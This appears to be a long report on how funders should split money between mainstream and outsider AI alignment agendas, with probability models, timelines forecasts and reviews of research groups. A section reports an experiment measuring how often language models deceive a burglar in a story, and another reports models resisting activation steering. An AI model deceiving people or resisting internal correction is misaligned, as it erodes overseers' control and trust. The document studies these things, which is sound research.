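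Theoretical work also relies on shared assumptions. Computer scientists often show that one problem is hard by assuming, without proof, that another is. If that assumption is false, every result that relied on it loses its support. Research on debate draws on this branch of computer science, so several safety guarantees could fail together if they relied on the same unproved claim. A funder should check for shared assumptions before counting five theory projects as five independent bets.

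### Work that labs will not pay for

A grant for research that a lab would have funded anyway adds little. A $1 million grant adds $200,000 of research on average if there is an 80% chance that a lab would have paid for the project, and $900,000 if the chance is 10%. The first project would have to be more than 4.5 times as valuable per dollar to be the better use of the money. Delaney and colleagues found that labs have little commercial reason to expand work on safety by design, so outside money probably adds more there than in training on feedback.

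However, labs employ many of the best researchers and know their own systems well, so their lack of interest could be a sign that an idea is bad. A funder needs to know why the labs are not interested. If a lab turns down a project because its researchers expect it to fail, that counts against the idea. If the lab's reason is that the project would not improve a product for years, that hardly counts against the idea. If the reason is that the project would make training more expensive, the main concern is whether anyone would use the results.

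Other donors can make a grant redundant too. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. A small donor would probably change less by giving Resolution another $1 million than by funding a theorist whom nobody else supports.

Money may not be the main limit either. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that its hiring could worsen the shortage for others. It does not currently plan to recruit people who need substantial mentoring. Hiring a theorist from another alignment nonprofit would not increase the number of theorists in the field, but bringing one in from outside would, as happened when Resolution co-founder Daniel Murfet left a tenured post in mathematics. Paid positions for young researchers with their own agendas might therefore add more than another large grant to an established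 team.

### Small tests of unexplored ideas

AE Studio, a software consultancy that moved into alignment from work on brain–computer interfaces, argues that researchers have explored only a small part of what might work, so the field should take "many shots on goal". If 100 ideas each have a 1% chance of being crucial, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. AE Studio's "neglected approaches" programme began with a list of ten ideas, from copying the brain's mechanisms of empathy to lobbying governments for research money.

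AE Studio treats the ideas as independent for simplicity, but five of its ten ideas rely on neuroscience or brain–computer interfaces and could fail together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that ideas of this kind can work at all and that, if they can, each has a 5% chance of working. Each idea still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the 100 works falls from 63% to 20%. Adding another 900 ideas of the same kind would barely raise that chance.

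The programme makes more sense as a series of cheap tests. Suppose that 5% of ideas work, that developing one costs $1 million, and that a working one is worth $10 million. A funder who develops ideas at random loses an average of $500,000 on each. If a $50,000 test passes 80% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones, the funder drops most of the bad ideas early and gains an average of $215,000 per idea tested. But if the test passes 40% of bad ideas, the funder loses an average of $70,000 per idea tested, so the test is useful only if it screens out enough of the bad ideas.

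Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, ran such a test for AE Studio. Some neuroscientists think that empathy depends on the brain representing other people in much the same way as itself. The team tried to create a similar overlap in language models:

1. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. In one, the model planned to steal an object and had to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob planned to steal it and the model had to suggest a room to Bob.
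2. They measured how much the model's internal activity at one layer differed between the two prompts.
3. They adjusted the model to make the difference smaller.
4. They tested the model on a story in which it wants an expensive object that Bob also wants to steal, and Bob asks where it is. Pointing Bob to the room with a cheap object counted as deception.

The team also tried two different stories, about a treasure hunt and an escape room. The table shows how often each model was deceptive.

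| | Mistral 7B | Gemma 27B | CalmeRys 78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar, original model | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Burglar, model told to be honest | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Burglar, after overlap training | 17% | 9% | 3% |
| Treasure hunt, before and after training | 100%, then 99.7% | 100%, then 0% | 99.6%, then 0% |
| Escape room, before and after training | 99%, then 59% | 99%, then 7% | 100%, then 0.5% |

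Scores on a test of general ability fell slightly for the two larger models but not for the smallest. The method barely affected Mistral in the treasure hunt, but the larger models did well on stories the team had not trained them on.

Training all three models, five times each, took only about 65 minutes on one graphics processor. However, the test could not show that overlap caused the improvement, because a model that had simply learned to name the room with the valuable object would also have scored well. Carauleanu and colleagues did not compare their method with ordinary training on honest answers, though that would probably have taken only about another hour of training. In Gemma, their first measure of overlap, taken across the whole network, did not change, and they found an increase only after switching to a different set of layers. The workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest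 AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* also reported a much higher starting rate of deception for Mistral, 95%, so the rate may depend heavily on details of the set-up. These results justify a second, better-controlled experiment but not yet a large programme.

A small project can also produce results useful to other agendas. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed models' internal activity towards irrelevant topics. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, openly corrected itself and improved its answer 3.8% of the time, while four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. Five models are too few to establish that more capable models resist more, but if that is the case, safety methods that steer a model from the inside could become less reliable. The AE Studio team used sparse autoencoders, the standard interpretability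 tool, so research on a neglected question can still depend on the same tools as mainstream work.

Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that 15 people work full-time on AE Studio's programme. AE Studio complained in a comment on Arb Research's review that the review had listed three of the company's papers under invented titles. In 2026, AE Studio offered six outside researchers two weeks of engineering help each, funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The most promising project could get another three months. Two weeks may be enough to test a new training method, but it is hardly enough to find a good definition of agency, so the argument that neglected ideas are cheap to test supports unusual experiments better than it supports theory.

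AE Studio also looks for methods that make models both safer and more capable, because it thinks alignment achieved this way is more likely to last as systems improve. Labs would have a reason to adopt these methods, but charities have less reason to fund a method the more a lab would gain from it.

### What cheap proofs change

Theory used to be slow partly because few people could do the mathematics. Frontier AI systems can now make real theoretical progress, as Resolution argues, and theorists have more ways to check a result than researchers who are only trying to raise a score. Resolution's launch announcement cited an AI system that had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. People had developed the system interactively, then let it work by itself on a large set of problems.

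These problems had precise statements, and mathematicians already knew that they wanted the answers. Alignment has few problems like that. Even Resolution, which is betting on automated theory, suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. According to MATS, suitability for working with one of its theory mentors is roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. Someone with great mathematical depth but no philosophical skill might struggle to see which theorems are useful. An AI system that could prove almost anything but couldn't tell what matters for safety would have the same problem, and models have so far done poorly at choosing between safety proposals.

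Knowing what to prove is probably now scarcer than the ability to prove it. Making proofs instant would speed up a theorist's work by a factor of only 1.4 if proofs take up 30% of their time, and by a factor of 3.3 if they take up 70%.

This calculation probably understates the benefit, because proofs also help people choose definitions. A theorist may define a safe agent and discover months later that the definition also fits an agent that does nothing or one that tricks people into switching it off. If an AI system can find such a problem in an afternoon, the theorist can try dozens of definitions in a year instead of three or four. Faster proofs therefore strengthen the case for funding theory, mainly for funding people who are good at posing questions and the computing power to answer them, but they weaken the case for hiring more people to write proofs.

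The benefit will also vary between agendas. Research on heuristic explanations, described below, has already produced conjectures in complexity theory that an AI system could work on now, while agent foundations has fewer such problems. Access may also limit the benefit, because outside theorists cannot use an unreleased model unless the lab lets them. Resolution expects that it may need strong security before labs will share their best systems.

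### Five alternatives and what they would deliver

The table compares five alternatives using the assumptions discussed earlier, such as resemblance to today's systems and visibility of bad behaviour. The entries are judgements.

| Agenda | What it avoids relying on | What it still needs | What it would deliver if the main agendas failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic explanations | Visibility | Neural networks, adoption | Estimates of failures too rare to appear in tests |
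| Learning theory and agent foundations | Resemblance, visibility, AI labour | Years of work, adoption | A precise description of a system worth building |
| Scientist AI | Giving a system safe goals | Some resemblance, adoption | A source of advice, and a check on other systems |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Resemblance, visibility | AI labour, adoption | Actions with a proof that they obey a safety rule |
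| Resolution's programme | Learning from failures | AI labour, some resemblance, adoption | Grounds for confidence before training, or evidence of obstacles |

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on heuristic explanations, which use the structure of a neural network to predict its behaviour. Suppose a model does something disastrous on one input in a million. A test of 100,000 inputs would miss this 90% of the time, but a billion uses would produce about a thousand disasters. If the disaster requires three unrelated conditions, each true of one input in a hundred, somebody who understood the network could calculate the risk by multiplying the three probabilities, without ever seeing a failure. Real networks are far more complicated than this example. The current goal, according to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, is to make predictions certifiably at least as accurate as those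 from running the network on random inputs.

ARC researchers have beaten random sampling at estimating rare outputs of small language models, but a method for large ones is still a long way off. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the agenda an "ambitious bet" and expects the organisation to grow rapidly. A critic in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* doubts that the agenda can handle scheming. An explanation of a model can only include so much, and the critic could not see how to ensure that it covers scheming without also covering countless other things that don't affect the model's performance. Someone at ARC replied in 2026 that it had much clearer answers than a year earlier, though they might not reassure the critic. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* would prefer a less ambitious version that helps other interpretability researchers check their assumptions.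 That version could be useful even if the full plan failed.

One branch of learning theory, the learning-theoretic agenda, aims for a mathematical account of agents that covers both people and the AI systems we want. It would define what it means for two agents to be aligned, then work out what a training process must do to produce an aligned one. Arb Research's 2025 review lists six outputs from the agenda. Together with agent foundations, it has produced definitions and theorems but no method that labs use to train their main models. This work would be most valuable if the main agendas failed because researchers had been aiming for the wrong thing, though engineers would still have to build a system that fits the theory.

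Scientist AI comes from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, and is one of the 60 projects that UK AISI's fund supports. The system would estimate how likely statements are to be true without pursuing goals. A developer could ask it how likely another AI system's plan is to cause harm, and block the plan if the risk is too high. Arb Research's 2025 review lists only two outputs from the project. The system might not understand the plans of a much more capable AI, and Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to lag behind ordinary systems. People could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would achieve a goal and then taking that action.

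In guaranteed-safe AI, a system produces a plan or program along with a proof that the plan or program satisfies a formal safety rule in a formal model of the world. A gatekeeper lets it through only if it can verify the proof. Developers would not need to know what the system believes, but the rule and the model would have to describe the world correctly.

Some of the best practical evidence for this agenda comes from a lab, Anthropic. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Verifying a single operating system kernel once took 20 person-years. The new proofs show, for example, that certain programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such proofs could make it harder for a dangerous system to break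 into other computers, but nobody can yet write an equally exact rule against misleading the public.

Resolution, which launched under the name Sequent, plans to work in several of these areas at once. In *Import AI 461*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) called its programme a portfolio of under-resourced bets. One part is singular learning theory, which studies how a network's structure develops during training. Resolution hopes this will show when to intervene in training, while debate helps determine what to teach. The organisation is six months old, so its founders' earlier work is a better guide to its prospects than anything it has produced.

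Resolution relies heavily on AI labour, as many of the labs' plans do, and is not confident that automated research will work in time. So if AI systems turn out to be bad at alignment research, the largest grant for theory and the labs' own programmes could both fall short. All five alternatives also need someone to adopt their results, so funding all of them would do little to protect against the risk that nobody does.

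### Low odds, weak feedback and no route into the labs

A theory helps only if it is right, ready in time and used. Suppose the chances of these are 10%, 30% and 30%, each assuming the previous conditions are met. The overall chance is 0.9%, below the 1.2% that an outsider needed in the favourable version of the earlier example. If the chance of use doubles to 60%, the overall chance rises to 1.8%. Helping a lab try a result can therefore raise the overall chance as much as making the theory twice as likely to be right.

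Weak feedback makes it hard to know whether the 10% is realistic. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a real system. Better proofs would not have made MIRI's early theory easier to apply to neural networks. Funders can ask theorists for falsifiable predictions about current models. ARC's comparison with random sampling is a good example, and Resolution plans to alternate between theory and experiments for the same reason. But theories that must succeed on today's models will tend to be about those models, so funders who want better feedback will have to give up some independence.

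The case is weakest on how this research would reach the labs. Resolution itself says that none of the existing theory nonprofits has yet changed how deep learning works at the frontier. AE Studio has come closer with a method it developed with Anthropic. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes adding small removable modules to a model and training it so that knowledge of a particular subject, such as virology, collects in one of them. A developer could then delete that module before giving the public access to the model.

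In tests on a model with 800 million parameters, deleting modules worked almost as well as never training on the dangerous data. Attempts to train the knowledge back in largely failed. With four modules, one training run gave 16 possible versions of the model. But a standard technique, which adds small adapters to a model trained without the dangerous data, did about as well in the main tests. A reader of AE Studio's announcement asked whether the method would still help once models keep learning and can work out the missing knowledge themselves.

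Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any production model and may never use it. The method also addresses misuse, which labs already have strong reasons to prevent. Its progress is therefore only weak evidence that a lab would adopt an unusual method against misalignment. Its funding also doesn't show that an independent grantmaker found it promising, because the same person heads AE Studio and the foundation that paid for it.

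Some theoretical results could be useful even if no lab adopts them. Resolution plans to look for obstacles as well as solutions. It stayed outside the labs partly because that would make it easier to speak out if it found only obstacles. If it proved that a widely used safety method must fail under realistic conditions, regulators could cite the proof when deciding whether to allow a new system, though governments would have to be willing to act on it.

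## The case for concentrating effort

Someone can accept that the main agendas share assumptions and still want funders to leave most of the money where it is. Supporters of concentration can grant premises 1, 3 and 4. They doubt premise 2 because a good idea attracts researchers without pressure from funders. They also think the shared assumptions are probably true, since these describe the systems that labs are building. They reject premise 5 because alternatives take time and skilled people that the field cannot spare.

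### Some agendas are much more promising than others

Spreading money evenly makes sense only if agendas are about equally good. Suppose that 100 researchers can choose among ten agendas with independent outcomes. With enough people, the best agenda would have a 40% chance of success and each of the others a 2% chance. As in the earlier example with 100 researchers, ten people give an agenda half its maximum chance of success. The table shows the chance that at least one agenda succeeds, depending on whether the funder's favourite is the best.

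| People assigned | Favourite is the best agenda | Favourite is a weak agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 100 on the favourite | 36% | 2% |
| 64 on the favourite, 4 on each of the others | 38% | 17% |
| 10 on each agenda | 27% | 27% |

A funder who has picked correctly does far worse by spreading people evenly than by putting everyone on the favourite. Even the best split, about 64 and 4, beats full concentration by less than two percentage points.

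However, full concentration beats an even spread only if the funder picks correctly at least 73% of the time. Nobody knows whether funders can do this. In the TASTE experiment, people matched experts' choices between two safety proposals an estimated 77% of the time, and choosing the best of ten agendas is harder. The split of 64 and 4 beats an even spread if the funder is right at least 48% of the time, and it beats full concentration whether or not the funder is right.

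That split is still very concentrated, with 16 people on the favourite for each person on any one alternative. Arb Research's estimates imply that at least 50 times as many people work on iterative alignment as on the average theory agenda, although many of those in iterative alignment are mainly improving products. Differences in promise are a good argument against equal shares, but hardly anyone proposes those. They are a weak argument against moving a few more people to small agendas.

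The current favourites may not be very promising either. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who heads ARC and recently joined OpenAI's board, doubts that any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope, which again relies on AI labour, is that AI systems will find the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving.

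### Powerful systems may arrive soon

An agenda that needs ten years is worth little if somebody builds a dangerous system in two. METR tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, so at that rate they would reach nearly seven working weeks in late 2027.

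The growth rate of METR's time horizon seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain completion times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. But if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an error that large changes the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

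AI is also speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Five days after METR published this, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for accelerated research in its own safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold is two years of normal progress in one year, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. Anthropic based its conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure.

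Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Some forecasters still revised their views substantially in response. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect that in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development, AI systems will be good enough at research for a company to prefer them to the best human team in the world.

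A slow agenda is worth less when there may not be time to finish it. Suppose a theory has a 12% chance of working but would take six years, while a better monitoring method has a 4% chance and would take one. A funder who sees a 90% chance of having at least one year and a 20% chance of having at least six should give the monitoring method a 3.6% chance of working in time and the theory a 2.4% chance. If the chance of having six years is 60%, the theory's chance rises to 7.2%, which makes it the better choice. Two funders who agree about the quality of the theory can therefore disagree about whether to fund it.

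### Could AI speed up the slow agendas too?

A theory expected to take six years might take less time if AI speeds up all research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more productive AI could make researchers. Training compute is growing at its usual rate, so software must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour, and if both matter equally, labour must become four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate for today to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

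Theory would benefit this much only if AI could do nearly all of the work. If proofs take up 30% of a theorist's time, a six-year project would still take about 4.2 years even if AI produced the proofs instantly.

AI may help less with the rest of the work, which depends more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR now rates the newest models' test designs as borderline acceptable, up from clearly inadequate a year ago. For now, though, AI probably speeds up progress towards powerful systems more than progress towards a good theory of alignment, which strengthens the case for fast methods.

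### Forecasters who expect a longer wait

Other forecasters think the field has more time. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now expects automated AI researchers in 2027, put the chance of such an explosion before 2029 at over 50%.

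Evidence from ordinary work also suggests a longer wait. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If real-world performance improves at METR's rate, a 33-fold gap means a delay of only about 18 months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October, and at that pace the delay could be far longer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on its own work tasks.

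Forecasts of this kind have been changing too quickly for a funder to rely on any one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said earlier this year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected it by 2030 and possibly next year. Less than three months before Lifland and colleagues published their update, the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer.

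Corrections to forecasts can also overshoot. In January, Cotra's median forecast was that models would have a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. Two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her January forecast, but the comparison is rough because METR had added harder tasks in the meantime.

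Uncertainty about when powerful systems will arrive is a reason to fund both fast and slow work. Suppose that fast work helps only if they arrive soon, and slow work only if they arrive later. If n people work on one kind, it has a 0.3n/(n + 10) chance of success in the case where it can help. The table shows how to divide 100 researchers between the two.

| Chance of early arrival | Best number on fast work | Chance of success | Chance with everyone on the likelier case |
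|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 25.5% | 21.8% |
| 60% | 56 | 25.1% | 16.4% |
| 80% | 70 | 25.5% | 21.8% |
| 95% | 88 | 26.4% | 25.9% |

Even someone who is 80% sure that powerful systems will arrive soon should leave 30 of the 100 people on slow work. If we assume that Erdil puts this probability at 20% and Kokotajlo puts it at 60%, their allocations would differ by only 26 people.

In the table, both kinds of work are equally promising, which supporters of concentration would dispute. If slow work could never have more than a 3% chance of success, the person who is 80% sure should leave only about six people on it. Short timelines therefore count heavily against slow agendas that were already weak, but much less against good ones. Patel reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Christiano nonetheless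 runs an organisation that does theory, which is consistent because he still sees a two in three chance of having more time.

### Shared tools and Kuhn's essential tension

Research goes faster when many people work on one problem, because they can share tools, compare results on the same tests and understand each other's papers. Suppose a good set of research tools takes ten person-years to build and then saves each user a fifth of their time. An agenda with 100 people recovers those ten person-years in six months, but one with five people needs ten years.

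Researchers who start something new also face what some philosophers call a "novelty tax", the extra work of developing and justifying a new approach rather than adding to an established one (Rolin, Koskinen and colleagues, 2023, *Social and cognitive diversity in science*). If time is short, a small agenda may never get past this stage.

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, gave the best-known defence of working within a tradition in *The Essential Tension*, a 1959 lecture to a conference on scientific talent. He argued that most good research depends on settled agreement, although educators at the time tended to think of creative scientists as flexible people who question everything. Before Newton, for example, the several schools that studied light had no such agreement, and each built its own account from scratch. Individuals did good work, but the field made little lasting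 progress.

Kuhn also thought that tradition makes revolutions possible, because the scientists who notice when a result does not fit a theory are the ones who know exactly what it predicts. A successful scientist therefore has to both respect the tradition and be willing to overturn it, which Kuhn called the "essential tension".

Supporters of concentration can fairly cite this, but Kuhn added in a footnote that, strictly speaking, the professional group needs both qualities, while individuals can lean one way or the other. That is close to the portfolio view. Researchers on light came to agree because Newton's work won them over, and a funder can't produce such an achievement by paying everyone to use the same method. Alignment today looks more like the study of light before Newton, with several schools and no result that has persuaded most of them.

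Kuhn's point about anomalies also requires tests that can expose a mistake, which tests on current models may fail to do.

### When diversity stops helping

Diversity has drawbacks besides expense. Rolin and colleagues list the difficulty of communicating across specialities and the risk that a field splits into camps that never agree. Companies can also exploit disagreement among scientists to make a well-supported conclusion look doubtful. For example, an AI lab might cite widespread disagreement among alignment researchers to justify ignoring a warning about its models.

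The most detailed evidence on how much novelty a team can use comes from medicine and biology. Pelletier and Wirtz (2023), in *Sails and Anchors*, studied about 2.1 million papers published between 2000 and 2005 and listed in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research. They worked as follows:

1. They turned the text of each author's past papers into points in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together.
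2. They measured the distances between each author's papers. The tenth of authors with the widest range counted as highly exploratory, and those below the median as specialists.
3. They compared the make-up of each paper's team with how unusual its combinations of earlier knowledge were, how often later papers cited it, and whether it opened a new direction or consolidated an existing one.

Pelletier and Wirtz found that exploratory scientists helped a team combine distant ideas only if the team also had a substantial share of specialists. As a team's average member became more exploratory, novelty and citations both rose and then fell. Teams of mostly specialists tended to consolidate existing work, while teams with many of both types were the most likely to open new directions. Pelletier and Wirtz think that specialists question the explorers' ideas and connect the good ones to what the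 field already knows.

The study did not assign people to teams at random, so better scientists may simply have formed more balanced teams. It also measured novelty and recognition, not whether the work was correct. And it found no such limit for differences between the members' fields, which always seemed to help a team combine more distant ideas. For alignment, the study is better evidence for putting a wide-ranging theorist in a team with interpretability specialists than for refusing to fund the theorist.

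Pöyhönen's result that easy problems need little diversity supports concentration only if alignment is easy. In that case the main agendas will probably succeed, and a few people working on alternatives will waste some effort but do little harm. If alignment is hard, those alternatives could matter a great deal. The case for concentration is stronger if alignment is moderately difficult and current methods will work only with more people and more testing, because each researcher who leaves the main agendas then makes success less likely.

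### Working on the systems that labs are building

Research at or near a frontier lab deals with the systems that may become dangerous, and its results are more likely to be used in them. If a lab would use its own team's method 80% of the time and an outsider's 30% of the time, the outsider's method is as valuable only if it is about 2.7 times as likely to work.

According to Patel, METR spent three months studying Anthropic from the inside and saw evidence that it was not free to publish. An outside theorist deciding between a two-year and a ten-year project therefore knows less about the likely deadline than an employee who can see the data.

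Short timelines also make it more plausible that powerful systems will resemble current models. If those systems arrive in a year or two, labs will probably build them by improving the models they have. Work on current models would then carry over, and theories designed for any possible agent would offer less protection against a surprise. Together, the arguments from short timelines and resemblance are perhaps the most persuasive part of the case for concentration.

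The weakness of this argument is that AI systems could change a lot in a short time. If AI progresses at twice the normal pace, the next two years will bring four years' worth of progress, and four years ago ChatGPT had only just appeared. AI systems that do much of the research might also find designs that people would not have tried. The faster AI improves AI, the less confident we should be that the next systems will resemble the current ones, even if they are only two years away.

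Labs that work closely with their models can still back a method that disappoints them. Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, for example, hoped for a complete explanation of neural networks and did not get it.

### Skilled researchers are scarcer than money

A weak project takes up the time of whoever works on it, and often also the time of a mentor and a grant investigator. A funder who spends $300,000 on a researcher for a year can probably raise another $300,000. But the funder can't recover the year, and finding another researcher of the same quality may take much longer than raising the money.

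New donations make this argument stronger. If the money for alignment triples while the number of experienced researchers grows by a fifth, the other work that a project's staff could have done will become a larger part of what is given up to run it. The "acceptable cost" in premise 5 should therefore be measured in researchers' time at least as much as in dollars.

Hiring a theorist from outside alignment takes little away from other agendas, since many theorists would not be especially good at post-training or want to do it. Moving a leading control researcher to an unpromising theory is a much greater loss. A funder worried about scarce talent should therefore recruit people from outside the field for neglected agendas, and be careful about hiring from the field's best teams.

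### Methods, assumptions and institutions

Researchers in a field can concentrate on the same methods, depend on the same assumptions or work in the same few institutions. People often discuss these three kinds of concentration as one. The entries in the table are judgements about which of them each argument supports.

| Argument | Same methods | Same assumptions | Same institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
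| Some agendas are more promising | Yes | Only if they are probably true | No |
| Powerful systems may arrive soon | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Research is cumulative | Yes | Partly | No |
| Explorers need specialists | Partly | No | No |
| Labs have the frontier models | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Skilled researchers are scarce | Yes | No | Partly |

Most of the arguments for concentrating effort support shared methods. They give weaker support to shared assumptions, which are mostly a side effect. Fast methods tend to be ones that work on current models, so researchers who choose them for speed also end up relying on future models being similar. Shared vocabulary can have the same effect, since a term such as "feature" in interpretability already contains a guess about how networks represent concepts. Neither effect is a reason to want shared assumptions, which can cause several agendas to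 fail for the same reason.

Researchers can often share methods without sharing assumptions. Control researchers use the same language models, software and coding tasks as people who train models on feedback, but they assume that the model may already be working against them. They avoid most of the extra work that a new approach requires, and their research could still be useful if the training fails. Diversifying this way takes less effort than starting a theory from nothing, but it gives no protection if future systems are completely unlike language models.

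Access to frontier models is the main reason to concentrate researchers in a few institutions, but researchers can get access without working for a lab. METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data, and a lab could offer similar access to outside alignment researchers. The lab would still decide what the rest of the field can learn from their work, as the redactions show. Having fewer funders also makes it less likely that a single careless donor will pay for a harmful project that everyone else has turned down.

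## How much to diversify, and ways to pay for it

Most arguments for concentrating effort are compatible with a few grants to outsiders, so a funder has to decide how many to make. The model with one shared assumption gives a break-even point, the probability of success above which an outsider is a better choice than one more mainstream agenda.

### The break-even chance for an outsider

Suppose, as before, that N mainstream agendas share an assumption that holds with probability q, and that each then succeeds with probability p. One more mainstream agenda helps only if the assumption holds, the other N fail and the new one works, which has probability qp(1 − p)^N. An outsider that does not need the assumption helps if it works and all N mainstream agendas fail. If its own chance of success is s, it is the better choice when

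s > qp(1 − p)^N / [1 − q(1 − (1 − p)^N)].

The denominator, the current chance that everything fails, is 61% with q at 0.6, p at 0.3 and three mainstream agendas. A fourth mainstream agenda would add 6.2 percentage points to the chance that at least one succeeds, so the outsider needs about a 10% chance of success (6.2 divided by 61) to add as much. With ten mainstream agendas, the required chance falls to the 1.2% mentioned earlier.

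| Outsider's break-even chance | 3 mainstream agendas | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.6, p = 0.3 | 10% | 6.0% | 1.2% | 0.04% |
| q = 0.9, p = 0.3 | 23% | 18% | 6.1% | 0.2% |
| q = 0.6, p = 0.1 | 5.2% | 4.7% | 3.4% | 1.5% |

(The earlier figure of nearly 10% for q = 0.9 and ten agendas used a p of 0.2, to keep each agenda's overall chance at 18%.)

The number of mainstream agendas makes the biggest difference, but agendas are hard to count because several projects can share one idea. Ten projects that use sparse autoencoders, for example, are hardly ten separate agendas. If a field's ten projects are variations on three ideas, an outsider agenda needs a 10% chance of success to be a better bet than a new fourth idea, but only a tiny chance to be a better bet than an eleventh variation.

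Three other changes to the example with ten agendas also matter:

- If each mainstream agenda keeps a 3% chance of success when the assumption is false, the outsider needs 4.5% instead of 1.2%.
- If the outsider works only when the assumption is false, it needs just 0.5%.
- If the outsider costs a fifth as much as a mainstream agenda, it needs about a fifth of the chance. The cost includes researchers' time as well as money.

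Nobody can estimate these inputs precisely. A funder who cannot decide whether q is 60% or 90% should use 75%, which gives a break-even chance of 2.3% with ten agendas. Uncertainty about p also raises the break-even chance. If p is equally likely to be 0.1 for every agenda or 0.5 for every agenda, the outsider needs a 2.1% chance of success to break even, compared with 1.2% if p is certainly 0.3.

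The outsider's own chance is at least as uncertain, and few people could reliably tell a 1% chance from a 5% one, so the calculation is most useful at the extremes. In a field with ten mainstream agendas, an outsider with a 10% chance is worth funding in every case in the table, and one with a 0.1% chance is worth funding only if the work costs very little. For chances in between, a funder would do well to pay for a small test or a second opinion first.

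### Dividing ten grants

Suppose a funder starting a field from nothing can make ten grants of equal size. The funder can choose from plenty of mainstream agendas, with q at 0.6 and p at 0.3, and five outsiders, independent of everything else, with chances of success of 5%, 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%. A funder who always picks the agenda that adds most to the overall chance of success would give the first six grants to mainstream agendas. The next four would go to the 5% outsider, a seventh mainstream agenda, the 4% outsider and an eighth mainstream agenda, in that order.

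This split of eight and two succeeds 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.3% for ten mainstream agendas. If q is 0.9, the split lowers the chance of success by 1.3 percentage points, and if q is 0.3, it raises the chance by 5.4 points. So a funder who is unsure about the assumption has little to lose from making a couple of grants to outsiders and could gain several times as much.

If outsiders are independent of each other, funding one reduces the value of every remaining grant by the same proportion, so it does not raise the break-even chance for the next outsider. There is therefore no natural quota, and the right number to fund depends mainly on how many have a decent chance of success. If the outsiders share an assumption of their own, funding one reduces the value of the next by more than it reduces the value of other grants.

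N should include agendas that other people fund, so if a field already has ten mainstream agendas, the 1.2% figure applies even to a new donor's first grant.

### One large funder or two

A single funder could use this method to build a varied portfolio. But the same few people would estimate q for every grant, so one mistake about q would affect the whole budget. A second funder might estimate q differently.

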